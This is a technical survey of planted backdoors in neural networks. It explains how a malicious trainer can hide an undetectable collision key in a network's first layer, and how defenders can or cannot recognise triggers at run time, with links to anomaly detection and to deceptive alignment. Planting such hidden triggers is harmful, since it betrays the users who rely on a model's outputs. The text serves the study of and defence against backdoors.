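Whereas an ordinary adversarial example flips the output, the key of this backdoor changes the input while leaving the output almost as it was. Two different inputs x and x′ form a δ-colliding pair for a network M if

‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length.

Collisions matter most for networks that turn each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar inputs get nearby lists. A bank might flag every application whose embedding is close to that of a known fraud. Someone who could produce collisions could then make the bank flag applications that are quite different from the fraud.

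The theorem covers networks of the form M(x) = g(Ax) that satisfy three constraints.

1. The first layer multiplies the input by an m × n matrix A of independent standard normal numbers, with m smaller than n. Training leaves this matrix unchanged.
2. The remaining layers, g, roughly preserve distances. There are positive numbers α and β such that α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for all u and v. The ratio β/α is the network's distortion.
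3. Every coordinate of the input is a whole number from a bounded range, such as a grey level from 0 to 255.

The first constraint is fairly natural, because a random matrix of this kind shortens the data while approximately preserving distances between data points. The second is more restrictive, because it allows "leaky" ReLU nodes, which multiply negative numbers by a small slope such as 0.01, but not ordinary ones, which turn negative numbers into 0. It also prevents later layers from reducing the number of coordinates. The bank's loan classifier doesn't qualify, because it has only two possible outputs and anyone can find a collision by taking two approved applications.

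Without the third constraint, collisions would be easy to find in every such network. Since A has more columns than rows, it sends some nonzero vectors to exactly zero, and these are easy to find with linear algebra. Those vectors generally have fractional entries, and if they are rounded to small whole numbers, A no longer sends them to exactly zero.

### Backdoor strength

The backdoor key is a vector z with n entries, each +1 or −1, and the trainer activates the backdoor by adding z to the input. Let δ₀ be the largest output difference that this causes on any input. Let δ₁ be a distance such that, without the key, every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding even one pair of inputs that collides within δ₁, even when given all the weights. The strength of the backdoor is δ₁/δ₀. If it exceeds 1, the key lets its holder produce, for every input, a closer collision than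 anyone else can efficiently find.

This ratio doesn't measure harm. Adding z to a picture changes each pixel by one grey level, which nobody would notice. The key holder can instead add a multiple of z, which increases the difference after the first layer by the same factor. But the result is still the original picture with a pattern of noise over it, and the key holder can't steer the output towards a chosen value. Bogdanov and colleagues leave stronger kinds of control as an open question.

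### Choosing the key before the matrix

Someone who receives a random matrix A has to search for a z that makes Az tiny. The malicious trainer avoids this search by choosing z at random first, then drawing each row of A from the normal distribution, conditioned on the row's inner product with z lying between −κ√n and κ√n for some very small κ. The rest of training follows the honest procedure. Since Az is tiny, A(x + z) is almost the same as Ax for every x, and g can increase the difference by at most a factor of β.

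The planted matrix does not have exactly the honest distribution. Call a sign vector a solution of A if its inner products with all m rows lie in the permitted range, and let N(A) be the number of solutions. The trainer could have arrived at A from any one of them, so matrices with many solutions turn up too often. If ρ₀ is the honest density, the planted density is

ρ₁(A) = ρ₀(A) · N(A) / E[N],

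where E[N] is the average number of solutions of an honest matrix.

Suppose there were only three honest matrices, all equally likely, with 99, 100 and 101 solutions. Planting would produce them with probabilities 0.330, 0.333 and 0.337, and the total variation distance between the planted and honest distributions would be 1/300. With 1, 100 and 199 solutions, the distance would be 0.33. The backdoor is therefore statistically undetectable if nearly all honest matrices have about the same number of solutions.

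Bogdanov and colleagues measure the spread of N by its second moment, E[N²]. The ratio E[N²]/E[N]² is 1 if N is constant and larger otherwise. Its logarithm equals the Rényi divergence between the two distributions,

D₂ = ln(E[N²] / E[N]²),

and a standard inequality then bounds the total variation distance by √(D₂/2). For the counts 99, 100 and 101, the ratio is 1.000067 and the bound is 0.0058, compared with the true distance of 0.0033.

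E[N²] is the sum, over all pairs of sign vectors, of the probability that both are solutions. If the two events were independent for every pair, the ratio E[N²]/E[N]² would be exactly 1. They are slightly dependent because two random sign vectors are rarely exactly perpendicular. Let ρ be their inner product divided by n. The dependence multiplies the probability for one row by at most 1/√(1 − ρ²), and for all m rows by at most (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2). Since ρ² is 1/n on average, the typical excess over 1 is about m/(2n).

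Nearly identical vectors depend on each other much more strongly, but such pairs are too rare to matter as long as E[N] is large. Setting κ to a suitable constant times 2^(−n/m) makes E[N] large enough. The slight dependence among the huge number of nearly perpendicular pairs therefore causes most of the variation in N. The full proof gives a total variation distance of at most √(m/n), up to constants and a logarithmic factor. The later layers can't increase this distance, because the trainer computes them from A in the same way in both cases.

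### How small the distance is and how strong the backdoor

If n = 10,000 and m = 10, the distance is √(10/10,000), or about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms, so even the best detector guesses right less than 52 per cent of the time. The strength grows as 2^(n/m), here 2¹⁰⁰⁰, divided by polynomial factors and the distortion. The polynomial factors are roughly √(mn), or about 300, but the distortion can be larger. Ten layers of leaky ReLU nodes with slope 0.01 may contribute a factor of 100¹⁰, or about 2⁶⁶, even if their weight matrices preserve distances perfectly.

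The bound on the distance is nearly tight, because an efficient detector achieves an advantage of order √(m/n) by summing the squares of all the entries of A. In an honest matrix, this sum averages mn = 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 447. Planting removes almost all of each row's component along z. Each of these components would have added 1 to the sum on average, so the average falls to about 99,990, which gives the detector an advantage of about 0.009.

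As with sparse PCA, the detector's advantage is small but not negligible. The guarantee is stronger than the Fourier backdoor's because it holds against every detector, but weaker because it permits an advantage that the hardness of CLWE would rule out. This advantage adds up over many models. If a platform received 10,000 models from one supplier, either all honest or all backdoored with separate keys, the total would differ by 2.2 standard deviations between the two cases, and the same test would be right about 87 per cent of the time.

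The ten-row example illustrates the formulas but would not be secure. The security proof relies on the hardness of lattice problems in m dimensions, which are easy when m is 10. The theorem also requires m to grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n. Taking n = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000 keeps the ratio n/m the same, so the distance is still about 0.03 and the leading factor is still 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but the lattice now has 1,000 dimensions.

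A backdoor this strong also requires weights with more than a thousand binary digits. The proof allows such weights, but ordinary networks use far fewer digits. If the trainer of the larger network rounded the planted matrix to the common 32-bit format, the rounding alone would give Az a length of about 0.001. Any outsider can reach a length of about 28 by changing only the coordinate whose column in A is shortest. If the later layers preserve distances, the strength of the rounded backdoor would therefore be in the tens of thousands at most.

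### Why outsiders cannot find collisions

Suppose an efficient outsider finds a pair of inputs x₁ and x₂ that collide within δ₁, with probability p over the choice of backdoored network. The security proof uses the outsider to solve a problem about the first layer alone.

1. Let v = x₁ − x₂, a nonzero vector of whole numbers. Since g multiplies every distance by at least α, the length of Av is at most δ₁/α. A collision in the whole network is therefore also a collision in its first layer, however the other layers were trained.
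2. The outsider succeeds on planted matrices, but the known hardness results concern honest ones. The Rényi divergence implies that it also succeeds on honest matrices, with probability at least p²/e^(D₂).
3. Anyone given an honest random matrix A can therefore train the remaining layers on it, run the outsider on the result and obtain a small whole-number vector v with Av close to zero.

Total variation distance would not be enough for the second step. If the distributions of planted and honest networks were 0.03 apart by that measure, an outsider could succeed on 1 per cent of planted networks and no honest ones. If their Rényi divergence is near zero, an outsider who succeeds on 1 per cent of planted networks must also succeed on at least about 0.01 per cent of honest ones, which contradicts a hardness result that allows only negligible success.

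It remains to show that finding v is hard. One argument, which Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, use, starts from CLWE, the problem behind the Fourier backdoor. Its vectors yⱼ come with numbers tⱼ that are either random or equal to γ⟨yⱼ, s⟩ + eⱼ (mod 1), with s secret and the errors eⱼ small. Take the vectors yⱼ as the columns of A, find v and add up the products vⱼtⱼ. If the numbers follow the formula, the sum is

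γ⟨Av, s⟩ + Σ vⱼeⱼ (mod 1),

which is close to a whole number because Av, v and the errors are all small. If the numbers are random, so is the sum modulo 1. A collision finder would thus solve CLWE. The entries of v must be whole numbers here, since multiplying by a fraction would not respect "mod 1".

### Perceptrons and number partitioning

Researchers studied the first-layer problem, known as the symmetric binary perceptron, before anyone used it for backdoors. Given an m × n matrix A of standard normal numbers, the task is to find a vector x of ±1 entries that keeps every entry of Ax between −κ√n and κ√n. Solutions exist for κ down to about 2^(−n/m), but the best known efficient methods, which go back to Bansal and Spencer, only find solutions for κ down to about √(m/n). When n/m is 1,000, these values are about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and 0.03.

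Gamarnik, Kızıldağ, Perkins and Xu conjectured in 2022 that no efficient algorithm does much better. In *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (2025), Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved this up to lower-order terms, assuming that standard lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Their proof requires n to be much larger than m, and the case where n is a fixed multiple of m remains open.

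A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, which form the columns of a matrix B. The reduction uses a perceptron solver to find lattice vectors shorter than those in B.

1. Draw n random normal vectors, wide enough that their positions relative to the lattice are almost uniformly distributed. Let U be the matrix with these vectors as columns.
2. Express them in terms of the basis and keep only the fractional parts, which gives A = B⁻¹U (mod 1). This matrix looks random whatever lattice one started with. (A further step converts uniform entries to normal ones.)
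3. Give A to the solver, which returns a sign vector x such that e = Ax is tiny.
4. Since x has whole-number entries, B⁻¹Ux − e does too. Multiplying by B shows that Ux − Be is a lattice vector, and it is short because both of its terms are.

The solver receives only random matrices, but its solutions make progress on an arbitrary lattice. So if the lattice problem is hard in the worst case, the perceptron problem is hard on average.

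Colliding inputs may differ by any small whole numbers, not just by signs. The 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues covers this case, with entries between −B and B, where B is now a number, not a basis. They measure a solution by the length of Ax relative to the length of x, and find that the larger range lets efficient algorithms do better by a factor of about B.

One of their algorithms, Cool, adds or subtracts each column of A in turn, whichever keeps the running total shorter. It begins with multiples of B and finishes with small multiples that cancel most of what remains. The other, KernelRound, takes a random vector that A sends to zero and rounds its entries. Their lattice-based proof rules out algorithms that do better by more than a factor of about √m. A sharper bound nearly matches the algorithms but covers only a restricted class of algorithms, including many that process one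 column at a time.

With a single row, the perceptron problem becomes number partitioning, which means splitting a list of numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums. For n random numbers, some split achieves a difference of about 2⁻ⁿ. The best known efficient method, published by Karmarkar and Karp in 1982, repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference. On the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 it ends with a difference of 2, although a difference of 0 is possible (8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4). On long random lists it reaches about 2^(−c·log² n) for some constant c. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan show that, under a stronger assumption about lattices, no efficient method can reach 2^(−log³⁺ᵋ n) for any fixed ε > 0. A network with a one-row first layer can therefore also have a backdoor, with a strength close to 2ⁿ.

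### A secret about something every network has

With n = 10,000, m = 10 and κ = 12.5 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, an honest matrix has about ten billion solutions on average. Each would work as a backdoor key, but neither the honest trainer nor anyone else knows one. Calling this backdoor "planted" is therefore slightly misleading, because the malicious trainer differs from the honest one in knowing a solution, and the weights do not record who knows one.

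An outsider with unlimited computing power could still find collisions by exhaustive search, so the key gives the trainer no advantage over such an outsider. But finding collisions would not help the outsider tell whether the model has a backdoor, because an honest network has them too. Nor would it reveal the trainer's key, since every solution of a planted matrix is equally likely to be the one the trainer chose.

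As with the Fourier backdoor, a buyer can prevent this one by supplying the random numbers, which here are the entries of the first-layer matrix. An efficient trainer would then be no better at finding collisions than anyone else.

Collisions exist for every matrix with enough columns, not just for typical random ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs whose 10,000 coordinates are all 0 or 1. In the example, each of the ten entries of Ax lies in an interval of length about 8,000. If we cut each interval into 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 equal pieces, there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations of pieces, so two of these inputs must share a combination. Their values of Ax then differ by at most about 8,000/2¹⁰⁰⁰ in each entry. This pigeonhole argument does not identify which two inputs collide.

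A search problem is total if every instance has a solution. The class TFNP contains the total problems whose solutions are short and quick to check. According to *Separations in Proof Complexity and TFNP* (2022), no problem in this class can be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP.

Close relatives of the collision problem appear in this literature. *Number Balancing is as hard as Minkowski's Theorem and Shortest Vector* (Hoberg, Ramadas and colleagues, 2016) studies a version of number partitioning that allows some numbers to be left out, and groups it with other problems whose solutions exist by the pigeonhole principle. *Subexponential Algorithms for Total Search Problems in the Dense Pigeonhole Regime* (Czyżewska, Drabik and colleagues, 2026) considers the problem of finding two different 0–1 vectors that have the same image under a matrix of integers modulo q. It places this problem in PWPP,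 the subclass of TFNP for finding collisions in functions with fewer output bits than input bits.

Neither paper concerns neural networks, and Bogdanov and colleagues treat collision finding as an average-case cryptographic problem, without placing it in TFNP. The connection still helps in judging attacks. Czyżewska and colleagues give an algorithm that beats exhaustive search when n is much larger than m·log₂q, so that collisions are plentiful. The algorithm loses this advantage for collisions as close as those of the backdoor, because they correspond to log₂q of about n/m, which makes n and m·log₂q about equal.

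### Tests on images and on collision finders

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration with Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing, each 28 × 28 pixels. Their network produces embeddings, and its first layer reduces the 784 pixel values to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using these embeddings was about 89 per cent accurate on test images, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models. To keep altered pixels within the permitted range, they made the images greyer, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5 per cent. They then added a scaled-up key to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was.

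The demonstration shows that a network can satisfy the constraints and still learn something useful, but its first layer compresses too little for the theorem to guarantee much. Here √(m/n) is 0.57, and even a detector that only adds up the squared weights would have an advantage of about 0.16. The polynomial factors more than cancel the leading factor in the strength, 2^(n/m), which is only about 8. Bogdanov and colleagues did not estimate the total variation distance for this network.

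They also ran four collision-finding algorithms on single planted matrices, including Cool, KernelRound and a method that picks the shortest column. The table shows the results for n = 100, with the best of 100 runs for Cool and KernelRound. Each entry is the length of Az, apparently divided by √n and by the length of z. Smaller values mean closer collisions.

| Rows (m) | Planted key | Shortest column | Cool | KernelRound |
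|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Cool came closest each time, but its values were still 200 to 400 million times larger than the key's. Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at roughly 10⁹.

The fourth algorithm, LLL, looks for short vectors in lattices. It is the most serious threat because an extremely small κ makes the planted key an unusually short vector. In tests with n up to 50 and m equal to 0.3n, LLL failed to find the key when κ was at least 10^(−m/3). Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to defeat LLL in larger cases, but this is doubtful because LLL can run with as many digits as necessary. They also did not try stronger lattice algorithms. The experiments therefore leave open whether a determined outsider could recover the keys in the table.

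These matrices also fall outside the statistical theorem. They use κ of about 10⁻⁹, while for n = 100 and m = 10 the theorem requires κ to be at least about 2⁻¹⁰, a million times larger. At 10⁻⁹, an honest matrix has about 10⁻⁶¹ solutions on average, so a detector with unlimited computing power would recognise a planted matrix by checking whether a solution exists. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that such backdoors may still be computationally undetectable, but they have no proof. Their evidence is that every row of a planted matrix passed a standard test of normality. That test examines the distribution of the entries and ignores their order, so it could hardly detect a relation that depends on the sign attached to each entry.

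### Proving who trained a model

An honest trainer can use the same construction to prove authorship. The trainer plants a key z, publishes the network and later reveals z as evidence of having trained it. Anyone can check the claim by running the network on the all-zero input and on z and comparing the outputs. Under the same lattice assumptions, nobody else can efficiently produce a vector that passes this check, even with access to all the weights. Planting the key has almost no effect on the network's behaviour, because networks with and without a key have nearly the same distribution.

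Once the trainer reveals z, it no longer works as proof, because anyone who has seen it can make the same claim. Bogdanov and colleagues propose using a zero-knowledge proof instead, which convinces a verifier that the trainer knows a suitable z without disclosing it. They expect such proofs to be practical because the check is simple.

The theorem protects only the exact network that the trainer published. A thief could choose a new key and adjust the first layer to fit it. For n = 10,000, this changes each weight by only about 1 per cent of its typical size. The altered network would behave almost like the original, but it would support the thief's claim, and the original key would no longer produce an unusually close collision. The trainer would need other evidence to settle the dispute, such as a dated record of the first version.

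## Recognising a trigger when it arrives as an input

A bank that cannot tell whether its classifier contains a backdoor can still examine each application before acting on the classifier's decision. If an application is a trigger, the bank already has the input that a detector given only the model would have to find. Christiano and colleagues study how much this helps using a game between an attacker and a defender.

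### The rules of the game

The game takes place within a class F of functions that label n-bit inputs with 0 or 1, such as all the classifiers that one network architecture can represent. A number ε limits how often the backdoored function may differ from the original.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's algorithm, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
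3. After seeing x*, the attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It is valid if it differs from f at x* but on at most an ε fraction of inputs drawn from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. It wins by accepting f or rejecting f*, and it also wins whenever it receives an f* that is not valid.

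The defender can read the full description of the function it receives and draw further inputs from D. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, where random guessing wins half the time.

In the bank's case, the company builds a classifier. An ordinary applicant whom the company did not select then offers to pay, and the company alters the classifier to reverse its decision on that person's application. This is closer to the tax authority's secret list of names than to the bank's altered digits.

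### Why the trigger must be random

The attacker must choose f before seeing x*, and this order matters. Suppose D is uniform and F contains 2ⁿ functions 1ₐ, where 1ₐ outputs 1 on input a and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, it could take f = 1_{x*} and f* = 1_b for a random b. These functions differ only at x* and b, so f* is valid for any ε of at least 2/2ⁿ.

The defender then receives either f with a random input or 1_b with x*. In both cases it sees a random function from F and an unrelated random input, so even with unlimited computing power it can only guess. The attacker achieves this by removing an exception already in f, which leaves no trace in f*.

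Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to some f = 1ₐ before the draw. To change the output at x*, it must choose the only function in F that outputs 1 there. The defender can therefore reject whenever the output is 1, which happens on a clean pair with probability only 2⁻ⁿ.

### VC dimension and the limit on every defence

Even under these rules, the defender loses if the class is flexible enough. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of k inputs if its functions can label them in all 2ᵏ possible ways, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Suppose each classifier in a class approves loans below some threshold and refuses the rest. The class shatters any single amount but no pair, because no classifier in it approves the larger loan and refuses the smaller one. Its VC dimension is therefore 1,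 the same as for the class in the last example.

For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence an unlimited defender can achieve lies between

1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε,

or is ½ where these expressions fall below ½. Confidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d.

The upper limit comes from an attacker who uses a shattered set of d inputs. The attacker picks one of them, s, gives each of the other d − 1 inputs probability ε (assuming (d − 1)ε ≤ 1), and gives s the remaining probability. It then chooses an f that labels s with 0 and the other inputs at random. If the trigger x* is not s, the attacker makes f* by flipping only the label of x*, which is possible because the class shatters the set. The labels are still random after the flip, so the defender cannot tell f* with x* from f with a random input other than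 s. It has to guess whenever the input is not s, which happens with probability (d − 1)ε, and it loses half of those games.

### Learning from small samples and taking a vote

To reach the lower limit, the defender tries to predict f's output on the input it received, and rejects the input if the function it was given outputs something different. The defender doesn't have f, so it bases its prediction on random inputs labelled by the given function, which agrees with f on nearly all of them.

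The prediction method dates from a 1994 paper by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. Given m − 1 labelled random inputs and one unlabelled one, it errs with probability at most d/m, where d is the VC dimension of F. It lists every way in which functions in F can label the m inputs, and joins two labellings by an edge if they differ on a single input. It then gives each edge a direction so that at most d edges lead away from any one labelling, which is always possible. The known labels leave either one possible labelling or two joined by an edge, and in the second case the method chooses the labelling that the edge points to. It therefore errs for at most d of the m equally likely choices of unlabelled input.

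A larger sample reduces this error but is more likely to include an input on which f and f* differ, perhaps x* itself. The defender sets m just above 1/(5ε), so that at most one sample in five is contaminated. It then repeats the prediction on r fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

For d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, each sample contains 200,000 inputs, and each prediction made from uncontaminated labels is wrong with probability at most 0.005. The defender can lose in two situations.

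- **It received f.** On average at most 0.5 per cent of the votes are wrong. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least half of them are wrong is at most twice that, or 0.01.
- **It received f\*.** If half the votes are wrong, then at least a quarter come from contaminated samples or at least a quarter would have been wrong even with f's own labels. The probability of the latter is at most 0.02, again by Markov's inequality. Contamination is independent from sample to sample and affects a fifth of them on average, so the probability that it reaches a quarter is at most e^(−r/200). With 1,400 votes this is below 0.001.

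With enough votes, the defender wins with probability about 0.985. More votes cannot remove the remaining errors, because every vote concerns the same input and the method may fail on that input each time. The proof also requires a random trigger, since the error bound of d/m applies only to an input drawn from D independently of f.

| Disagreement rate ε, for d = 1,000 | Guaranteed confidence | Upper limit for any defender |
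|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.985 | 0.9995 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.85 | 0.995 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.5 | 0.5005 |

Christiano and colleagues adapted the voting argument from a 2022 result by Hanneke and others about poisoned training data. The vote also estimates f's output, so the bank could mitigate a backdoor by using the vote in place of the classifier's answer, without flagging anything.

Christiano and colleagues also give a defence that doesn't relearn the function. The defender picks a random function h from F, favouring functions that closely agree with the one it received, and rejects the input if the two functions disagree on it. The probability of picking h is proportional to its prior weight times e^(−m·Δ), where Δ is the fraction of all inputs on which the two functions disagree. Replacing f by f* changes each of these probabilities by at most a factor of e^(2mε), about 7.4 for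 m = 1/ε, so the attacker has little influence over which h the defender picks. With a suitable prior, this method's failure probability is larger than the voting method's by only a logarithmic factor. The method needs only one draw of h. For neural networks, they suggest approximating it by slightly perturbing the weights.

### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method searches a graph that can be exponentially large, so the bank could not run it. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a defender can reach any confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, provided ε is less than 1 divided by some fixed polynomial in n and 1/δ. Without this condition on ε, the upper limit would mean that only trivial classes could be defended, even with unlimited computation.

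Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender keeps the voting scheme but trains an ordinary PAC learner on each sample. For 99 per cent confidence, it can train 922 hypotheses, each of which has an error rate above 1/1,200 with probability at most 1/1,200. Each vote based on clean labels is then wrong with probability at most 1/600. By the same argument as before, prediction errors reduce the confidence by at most 0.005, and contaminated samples reduce it by at most another 0.005.

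VC dimension no longer determines what is possible here. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025), efficient learners can match the sample sizes that VC dimension makes possible, for all classes of a certain natural kind, only if every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. Larger samples are a problem for a defender because they are more likely to be contaminated, so a learner that needs a hundred times as many examples can protect only against backdoors about a hundred times rarer.

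### Defence where learning is impossible

The converse fails, at least when all programs can query a random oracle, a public function whose outputs are independent random bits. The counterexample is a class of 2ⁿ functions, one for each n-bit key K, where f_K(x) is the oracle's output on K followed by x.

No efficient algorithm can learn this class. An algorithm that runs for 1.5ⁿ steps can output at most about 2^(1.5ⁿ) different hypotheses, and each hypothesis agrees with a random function on three quarters of all inputs with probability at most e^(−2ⁿ⁻³). For n = 100, there are at most about 2^(4 × 10¹⁷) hypotheses, and the probability for each is at most about e^(−1.6 × 10²⁹). So almost certainly, no hypothesis the algorithm could output agrees with the function on three quarters of inputs.

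But the defender can win simply by accepting everything. Any two functions in the class differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose. (If D concentrates on a few likely inputs, changing the output on any of them already exceeds ε.)

A defence that works only because no attack exists isn't very informative, so Christiano and colleagues extend the class. They allow each function one exceptional input with a fixed output, written openly in the function's description. A valid backdoor then always exists under the uniform distribution, and learning the class is still infeasible, but the defender can detect the backdoor by checking whether its input is the exceptional one.

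They conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the oracle, assuming only that one-way functions exist. The proof does not carry over directly, because two keys might produce nearly identical functions, and the attacker could then switch between them. The conjecture appears to be open.

### A trigger that stays hidden in plain sight

Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender for the class of all polynomial-size circuits can recognise a trigger noticeably better than by guessing. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an indistinguishability obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions. Christiano and colleagues' proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function, whose owner can produce a modified key that computes the function everywhere except at one chosen point. To anyone who has only the modified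 key, the output at that point looks like a fair coin toss.

A standard construction starts with a 128-bit key and applies a generator that doubles its length. The two halves become the keys for inputs that begin with 0 and with 1. Applying the generator to each half gives two more keys for the second bit, and this repeats for each remaining bit of the input. The first bit of the last key is the function's output. To puncture the function at x*, the owner gives out only the keys that branch off the path to x*, one for each of the n bits. These are enough to compute every output except the one at x*.

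In the game, the attacker lets D be uniform and takes f to be an obfuscated circuit for such a function, with a random key K. After seeing x*, the attacker builds a circuit that uses the punctured key on all other inputs and has the wrong output for x* hard-coded. Obfuscating this circuit gives f*, which differs from f only at x*, one of 2ⁿ inputs.

The proof that nobody can efficiently tell the clean pair from the backdoored one goes through two intermediate pairs.

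1. Replace the fresh random input in the clean pair by x*. Since x* is also random and independent of f, nothing changes.
2. Replace f by an obfuscated circuit that uses the punctured key and has the correct output for x* written into it. It computes the same function as f, so the obfuscation hides the replacement.
3. Flip the output written into the circuit, which gives f* with x*. Suppose a detector noticed the flip. Someone holding only the punctured key and x* could then write a proposed output for x* into the circuit, obfuscate it and run the detector to learn whether the proposal was correct. This would contradict the security of the puncturable function.

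No efficient detector notices any of these steps, so none distinguishes the first pair from the last.

With the signature backdoor, an engineer who holds a trigger can recognise it by using the checker in the model, but here holding the trigger does not help the engineer recognise it. A defender with unlimited computing power could do so easily. If n = 100 and every circuit can be described in at most a million bits, the VC dimension is at most a million, and the voting defence fails with probability about 10⁻²³.

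The theorem rules out a defence that works for all circuits, but it is less relevant to the bank's classifier because the original function f in the proof is pseudorandom, so no efficient learner could predict its outputs. The bank's classifier came from training, and the bank may be able to train a similar one from examples. The learning defence then works to the extent that the retrained classifier reproduces the original decisions. Kaneko adds that the attacker in this theorem must choose the function directly, which someone who only poisons the training data cannot do.

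Christiano and colleagues single out circuits of logarithmic depth, a class between the learnable classes and the class of all circuits. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that these circuits are not efficiently PAC learnable if it is hard to compute cube roots modulo a product of two suitable large primes. Computing such a root with the secret exponent normally takes a deep circuit because it requires repeated squaring. But if the input already lists the successive squares, a shallow circuit only has to multiply some of them together. Listing the squares does not help a learner, who could have computed them anyway. The hardness of learning rules out the learning defence for the whole class but not every other defence, and whether the class is efficiently defendable also appears to be open.

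### Measuring the depth of a decision tree

Decision trees can be defended with much less computation than learning requires. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, moves left or right depending on the bit's value, and outputs the label of the leaf it reaches. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, no path reads the same bit twice, and inputs are uniformly random. An input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so it reaches depth 30 or more with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about 10⁻⁶.

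The defender rejects any input that reaches depth 30 or more, so it almost never rejects a clean pair. The original tree was fixed before the draw, so it almost certainly sends a trigger x* to a leaf at depth 29 or less. Let k be the depth of the leaf that x* reaches in the backdoored tree. The two leaves have different labels, so the trees disagree on every input that reaches both. An input reaches both if it matches x* on the bits along the two paths. There are at most 29 + k such bits, so the trees disagree on at least a 2^(−(29+k)) fraction of inputs. If ε is below 2⁻⁵⁸, k must be at least 30, and the defender rejects x*.

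If 99 per cent confidence is enough, the defender can lower the threshold and reject at depth 17 or more, and ε only has to be below 10⁻¹⁰. An unlimited defender that learns and votes can tolerate more disagreement, up to about 7 × 10⁻⁸ for trees with 1,000 leaves over 100 bits. But the depth check uses no examples and takes no longer than evaluating the tree once.

Nobody knows whether polynomial-size decision trees can be learned efficiently from uniformly random examples alone, but they can be if the learner may also ask for the label of any input it chooses. A defender who has the tree can compute those labels, so the learning defence works here too, but the known algorithms evaluate the tree many times.

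The proof of the depth check depends on the uniform distribution, because it relies on each additional bit halving the share of matching inputs. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks exist for other functions that are constant on large regions, perhaps for other distributions too.

### Unusual mechanisms

Christiano and colleagues call the depth check a mechanistic defence, because it looks at how the tree arrives at an output and never runs the tree on other inputs. For a formula made of "and" and "or" gates, one might similarly look for a gate that receives a combination of values it would rarely receive on random inputs. Thomas Read found a counterexample. Writing "and" as a product and "or" as ∨, its four-variable version is

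f = x₄x₃ and f* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃.

Multiplying out f* gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃, so the two formulas disagree only on the input 1110. The same pattern works for n variables, where they disagree only on the input that is 1 everywhere except in the last place. On this trigger, each "or" gate receives a 1 from the calculation so far and a 0 from the new term. But random inputs often produce the same combination, for instance whenever the last variable is 1, the previous variable is 1 and the current one is 0. Every gate receives every combination on at least one in eight inputs. In the multiplied-out version, however, x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁ equals 1 on only a 2^(−(n−1)) fraction of inputs, so the trigger stands out. A defence of this type may therefore have to rewrite the formula first.

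Mechanistic anomaly detection is a related, mostly experimental line of work. Erik, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, describes it as flagging outputs that an AI system produces for unusual reasons. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that detectors using a language model's internal features separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none did so on all of them. The informal notes *MAD Agenda* return to the game and propose giving each function a short blacklist of inputs on which nobody should trust it. Any two functions in the class that nearly agree could then differ only on blacklisted inputs.

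### How far the guarantees reach

The figure of 0.985 is an average over random applications. The 2 per cent of triggers that the bank may miss could always be the same ones, and a company that can identify them and choose its customers would sell only to applicants with those triggers. The theorem also does not cover applications in which the digits of the loan amount have been altered, because these are not random draws from D.

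Christiano and colleagues consider run-time detection sufficient when the attacker has only one opportunity to modify the model. The company can use that opportunity to plant triggers for a hundred random applicants, and the bank still catches each of them with the same probability, as long as the total disagreement stays below ε. But if the company can install a new version after every rejection, a 2 per cent chance of escaping detection would give it a success after about 50 attempts on average. The bank also has to deal with false alarms, which the proof allows on up to 1 per cent of clean applications.

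The required agreement between f and f* is very strict for large models. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts the VC dimension of a neural network close to its number of parameters. For a network with ten million parameters, a guarantee of 99 per cent confidence would require ε below about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. A backdoor with a single trigger could easily meet this condition, but one that reacts to a whole category of applications would not. In practice, networks often learn from far fewer examples than VC theory suggests, which would also help a defence based on learning.

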